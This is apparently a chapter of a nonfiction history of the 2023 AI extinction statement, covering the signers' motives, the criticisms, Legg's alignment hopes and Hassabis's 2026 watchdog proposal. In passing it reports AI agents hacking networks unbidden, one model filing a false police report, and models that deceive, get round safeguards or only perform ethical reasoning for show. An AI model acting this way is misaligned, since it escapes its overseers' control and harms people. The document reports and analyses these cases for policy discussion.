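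### The sentence and its purpose

The Center for AI Safety published its statement on 30 May 2023. The signers endorsed a text of 22 words, quoted here in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested using a single sentence. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that a short text could unite experts who disagreed about the specific dangers or the remedies. He said a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message.

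More than 350 people signed at first. The organisers began with a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the risks. The statement then reached the major laboratories, where some employees signed it. The organisers said in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that they had verified signatures by email or personal contact. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed as heads of their companies. Nobody in Meta's leadership signed, nor did LeCun, who ran its AI research.

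The Center for AI Safety said the statement was meant to help people voice concern about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. If a hundred researchers are all worried but each thinks the others would laugh, none of them will speak. A public list of names removes that reason for silence. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had admitted their worries only in private. A month earlier, Tallinn had complained about the same contrast between private worry and public silence.

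Hassabis's explanation is close to the organisers'. He told Mallaby that he had "thought long and hard" about signing and would have liked an extra sentence on the benefits of AI. He signed because he thought credible people should oppose "the idea that there's no risk at all", which he associated with LeCun. Then, if anyone later said that LeCun saw no need for a debate about safety, there would be a list of serious people who thought one was needed.

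He agreed with LeCun that there was probably a safe way to build AI, but not that people would therefore use it. He argued that nobody yet knew what the safe way was, and that even if LeCun found it, half the world might still build AI the wrong way.

The second half of this argument applies to DeepMind as much as to Meta. By 2023 Hassabis no longer had the lead he had counted on to give him time for safety. If his objection to LeCun is right, building AGI carefully at Google isn't enough, and somebody also has to restrain everyone else building it.

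### Suleyman's signature

Suleyman also signed, probably within ten months of publication. The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories gives no dates, so he may not have been among the first 350. But it names him as chief executive of Inflection AI, which he ran until March 2024, and it seems to keep the job title each person had when they signed. For instance, it still lists Lila Ibrahim as DeepMind's chief operating officer, although she is now its chief AI readiness officer.

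In September 2023 Suleyman called the existential threat a "completely bonkers distraction", which makes it harder to read a strong belief into the signatures. If he had already signed the statement, he either changed his mind within four months or saw no conflict between the two positions. Otherwise, he signed it soon after ridiculing the subject.

He could have reconciled them by thinking that governments should have a few specialists working on extinction risk while everyone else discussed more practical problems. That view is coherent but very different from Legg's in 2011, and a person could sign the statement while holding either one.

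### What a signer accepts

Someone who signs the statement agrees that AI could cause human extinction and that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Signing doesn't commit them to a probability, a date, a policy, or any change at their own company.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is a claim about priorities and does not imply that the dangers are equally likely. Most pandemics and many nuclear wars would leave most of humanity alive, so a much smaller chance of extinction could deserve the same attention. If a signer thinks there is a 10% chance this century of a nuclear war that kills a billion people, the expected death toll is 100 million. Extinction would kill about 8 billion, so a 1.25% chance of it has the same expected toll. A signer who also cared about the people who would never be born could sign at a far lower probability.

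The sentence also does not specify whether extinction would come from misuse or from loss of control. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, Hendrycks listed "malicious use" among the immediate risks and treated future AIs' threat to human existence as a further risk, so he seems to have been thinking mainly of loss of control. Signers didn't have to agree with him, and Hassabis, whose earlier public warnings were mostly about misuse, could have signed with either danger in mind.

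### Marketing, regulation and distraction

Some critics thought the statement was good advertising. A company warning that its product might destroy the world also tells investors that the product is powerful, and AI firms gain when the public overestimates their systems. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the social harms of AI, objected to hearing about the risk from people who had invested billions in building AI.

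The organisers could reply that many signers had nothing to sell, including more than 100 professors of AI and Hinton, who had given up his job at Google. This is a good defence of the statement, but it does little to defend the executives, who could benefit from a warning that the professors gave in good faith.

Critics also charged that the large companies wanted rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Licensing can have that effect, since a $20 million licence would add 2% to a $1 billion budget but double the cost of a $20 million project. There was also some evidence that the companies were interested in such rules. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris that May to discuss regulation, and Roose reported that Altman supported making the developers of large models register for a government licence.

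But the statement doesn't mention licences, and many of its signers would have opposed them. The charge is more convincing against Altman, who had a specific proposal, than against Hassabis or Legg, neither of whom is known to have asked for licences at the time.

Critics at Human Rights Watch and elsewhere made a third objection, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. Suleyman had said much the same in 2015. Hendrycks answered that societies can manage several risks at once, and the press release called it crucial to deal with present harms too.

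He was right that the two aims don't conflict in principle, but regulators and newspapers have limited time, so one subject can crowd out another. Neither side had measured how far that happened. Some work also serves both aims. A method for detecting whether a model is deceiving its users would be useful against fraud today and against a system that hid its goals later.

Some sceptics thought AI was too immature to threaten anyone's existence, and pointed to the industry's missed deadlines on self-driving cars. That argument is weaker now, because by 2026 AI agents were breaking into companies' networks without being told to. Hacking a network is very far from causing extinction, but it shows that AI systems are now capable enough to cause trouble on their own.

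### Was it opportunism?

Most of the charge of opportunism doesn't apply to Legg. He called AI his top risk for the century in 2011, when DeepMind was seven months old and had nothing to sell and no regulators to influence, so he can't have invented the fear in 2023.

Legg's conversations with job applicants also provide evidence from the years in between. He told Time in 2023 that he often talked to applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose, to "see how they react to it". Ibrahim said that her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future. She was already the company's chief operating officer by January 2023, so if these conversations were part of her recruitment, they took place before the subject was fashionable. Legg probably wasn't trying to promote the company by frightening a senior candidate, but he also used the talks to look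 for people who were comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the art.

Legg's record doesn't explain why he spoke up that month, after saying so little to the press for years. Signing was also safe by then, because Google's senior vice president James Manyika signed too, so neither founder was defying his employer. Google could also profit from the statement whatever Legg believed. The 2011 interview is evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he risked anything by signing.

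None of this is evidence about Hassabis, whose own record is thinner. His warnings at Asilomar and to *Time* came before ChatGPT, and so before the commercial setback that might have made caution convenient. But he didn't mention extinction in either, and the story of his warning to Musk in 2012 comes from later recollections.

Hassabis's decision not to sign the pause letter counts slightly in his favour. DeepMind was behind OpenAI, and a freeze on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have let Google catch up if OpenAI had complied, so a purely opportunistic rival would have been tempted to sign. A cynic could answer that Google needed Gemini to beat GPT-4, not just match it, and that Hassabis rejected a letter that would have slowed him down but signed the extinction statement, which required no pause.

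That pattern would fit if Hassabis was sincere but thought the pause unworkable, or if he was insincere and wanted credit for caution, so it is weak evidence for either. His warnings from before ChatGPT are stronger evidence, because they make it unlikely that he took up safety in 2023 for commercial reasons. They don't establish whether extinction was the danger he had in mind.

### Legg's 70%

Legg sounded more hopeful in 2023 than he had in 2011. His safety team worked on alignment, the problem of getting powerful systems to do what their makers intend, and he told Time there was a 70% chance that he and others would solve it by 2028. "I have a feeling this is doable," he said. He thought later work had dealt with many of the difficulties that early researchers foresaw, such as getting machines to understand human values, and that many pessimists had not updated their views.

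He has a point about understanding. In 2008 it was hard to see how anyone would explain to a machine what people care about, and by 2023 a chatbot could discuss an ethical dilemma sensibly. But a swindler also understands what honest people value. The harder part is making a system act on that understanding when it could gain by doing otherwise.

Legg also gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. By his figures, there was a 30% chance that alignment would still be unsolved then. If the two were independent, the chance of having AGI in 2028 without a solution to alignment would be 15% (0.5 × 0.3).

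Early AGI and hard alignment may well not be independent. If AGI came early only in cases where alignment was easy, the chance of both could be zero. If AGI came early in every case where alignment was hard, it would be 30%. Legg didn't do this calculation, and none of the results is a probability of extinction. An AGI with faulty goals might do only limited damage, and one that obeyed its makers perfectly might help them kill a great many people.

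In October 2023 Legg told Patel that trying to contain or limit a very capable system was "probably not a winning strategy", so developers had to make it ethical from the start. He complained that language models give their first response without deliberating. Training them on feedback could improve those responses, but he thought this unlikely to be robust, because it corrects behaviour at scattered points in a huge space of possible situations. This criticism applies to learning from human preferences, a method he had helped to invent.

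He wanted the system to stop and think, as a person does before a hard decision:

1. It lists the actions open to it.
2. It uses a good model of the world to predict what would follow from each.
3. It judges those outcomes by the ethical values its makers have given it.
4. It takes the action that comes out as the most ethical.

Patel objected that people worry about an AI caring about different effects than they do, and that few worry about it failing to foresee the effects of its actions. Better planning, he argued, would only make an AI with different values more effective. Legg agreed that the system would also need a very good understanding of ethics, and that people would have to tell it which values to follow.

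That answer covers the third step only if the system uses the values it was given. A system with other goals could carry out the same procedure for show. Developers have since tested part of Legg's idea by training models to reason at length before they act. These models are much more capable, but some also misbehave in more elaborate ways. This doesn't refute Legg, who asked for reliable ethics as well as reasoning, but reasoning has evidently been easier to provide than reliable ethics.

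By September 2026 he was publicly emphasizing the gap between AI capabilities and safety. According to the headline of 凤凰网's summary of his *Financial Times* interview, he warned that capabilities must not run ahead of safety. As far as is known, he hasn't publicly revised the 70%, and the deadline he attached to it is now about two years away.

### Hassabis from racing to regulation

Hassabis talked less about alignment and more about competition. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, he said that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. He said rules would work only if most countries agreed to them, and he wasn't hopeful: "Just look at climate." The United States and Britain had just declined to sign the summit's communiqué, which contained no enforceable commitments.

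He made these remarks within days of announcing that Google would drop its ban on AI for weapons, partly because other countries were building such weapons. He was therefore responding to the race he was describing. A company can lose by stopping alone and still want everyone to stop together, so this isn't necessarily hypocritical. But his warnings about racing are weak evidence of what Google would give up.

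He worried about the AI systems themselves as well as about people misusing them. In June 2025 he told Wired (2025) that it could be "very bad" if developers built the first AI systems unsafely or with the wrong values. Two months earlier he had told Perrigo that losing control of autonomous systems was one of his two main concerns.

In July 2026, Hassabis set out a plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and that progress was outpacing researchers' understanding. He was confident that people could deal with the technical risks, but only if they gave themselves enough time, and he wrote that "currently, as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that".

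The American standards body he proposed would get most of its money from the industry and work roughly as follows:

- The body sets benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier models, and updates them as AI improves.
- Laboratories at first volunteer such models for testing up to 30 days before release.
- Testers look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards.
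- Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States, wherever it comes from.
- If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that he hoped the watchdog would be running before the end of the year. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other laboratories and European officials on the proposal. He warned that within 18 months, open models that no government could control might have dangerous hacking abilities and pose even graver biological and nuclear threats.

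The slowdown clause partly reverses his position on the pause letter. In 2023 he had asked who would monitor a pause, and he now had an answer, at least for companies that sell in America. But he had also said that a pause needed the whole world, including China, and an American body can't stop a Chinese laboratory from training a model for use at home. His worry that chips would improve during a pause would also apply to a slowdown. He may have come to think that a partial slowdown was better than none, or that the danger had grown enough to justify an imperfect remedy.

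The proposal is also modest compared with the three years of verification he had suggested at Asilomar nine years earlier. He believed by then that AGI was a few years off, and he asked for up to 30 days per model. The slowdown clause could allow for more time, but he didn't say what would trigger a slowdown or how long it might last.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, complained that Hassabis had a plan for finding out whether models were dangerous but none for what to do next. Others pointed out that the tests take place before release, but a company might use a dangerous model internally for months without releasing it. This is the more damaging objection, because Hassabis wrote about the need to keep control of "recursively self-improving systems". A company would first use such a system in its own laboratory, to build the next one.

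Hassabis's essay doesn't contain the word "extinction". He named cyberattacks and nuclear and biological threats first, then control of self-improving systems, and then "unknown issues". Soares was annoyed that Hassabis wrote only that "the experts disagree", when some experts put the chance of total catastrophe at around 5% and others at 50% or more.

He may have had a practical reason for the omission, since the administration he was lobbying had until recently wanted as little regulation as possible and already took hacking seriously. Readers who knew about the 2023 statement could see what he was alluding to when he wrote about keeping control, but others could easily come away thinking that the worst danger was a cyberattack.

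### Agents that hack

In September 2026, King Charles warned AI leaders, including Hassabis, of "existential dangers" at a summit in Scotland. Stan (2026), in *We will not lose control of our destiny*, reported that the summit ended without commitments and that Hassabis said AGI was a few years away.

On 14 October he told a conference in Dublin that recent hacking by AI agents was an early warning. Agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one of Anthropic's models had sent the police a false report of a murder. "Systems aren't that powerful yet, so the incidents aren't that major," he said, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026). He thought such incidents could become major in the next year or two unless companies and governments did more to secure the systems.

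The warning is closer to a fear of losing control than most of his earlier statements. In his July interview with Axios, he had used the phrase "warning shots" about AI-driven cyber risks in general, including criminals using AI as a tool. In Dublin he applied it to agents that had done things their developers didn't want. His reasoning, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026), was that the same weaknesses will have bigger consequences as the systems get stronger.

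The forecast was still about "major" incidents, which might mean a blackout or a bank failure. A week-long power cut that killed 10,000 people would be a major incident but nowhere near an existential catastrophe. Hassabis didn't say how an incident of that kind might lead to one.

Hassabis supported an international body to set safety standards and suggested borrowing methods from biology and the nuclear industry. But he didn't sign a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for similar limits, according to InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters. His reasons are not public, but he may have found the letter too rigid, since he wanted a certification process that was "proportionate with the risks" and could change quickly.

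This was at least the second time he had agreed with much of a group's account of the problem but declined to sign its proposed solution. He did sign the 2023 statement, which proposed no solution.

### The probabilities the signers give

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic in September 2026, after millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction, often at 10% or 20% and sometimes much higher. Signers of the 2023 statement have given very different answers about the risk, and not always to the same question.

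| Signer | Answer | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | Human extinction within three decades |
| Amodei | 25% | The future goes "really, really badly" |
| Ibrahim | "not zero" | AI wipes out humanity |
| Hassabis | Nonzero, and he suspects "significant" | A catastrophe caused by AI |
| Legg, 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of something like human-level AI |
| Legg, 2023 | 70% | Researchers solve alignment by 2028 |

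Hinton's, Amodei's and Ibrahim's answers come from Royle (2026), *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*. Royle took Amodei's 25% figure to be about human existence, but a future can go very badly without everyone dying, so Amodei's own estimate of the chance of extinction may be well below that. Legg is not known to have given a new probability of extinction since 2011.

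Hassabis told Mallaby that nobody has any idea of the percentage or the timescale. He described himself as a "cautious optimist" who thought things would go well if people had time to do the work properly. Ibrahim also declined to say more than "not zero", saying anything more would be a guess.

Hassabis's answer that the risk is "nonzero" is honest, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to do. Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying AGI by a year would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth but postpone medical advances that would have saved 20 million lives. If the risk is 1%, the delay prevents about 8 million expected deaths among people now alive, so by that measure it isn't worthwhile. If the risk is 20%, the delay prevents about 160 million and is clearly worthwhile. Both risks are nonzero, so Hassabis's answer is compatible with either decision.
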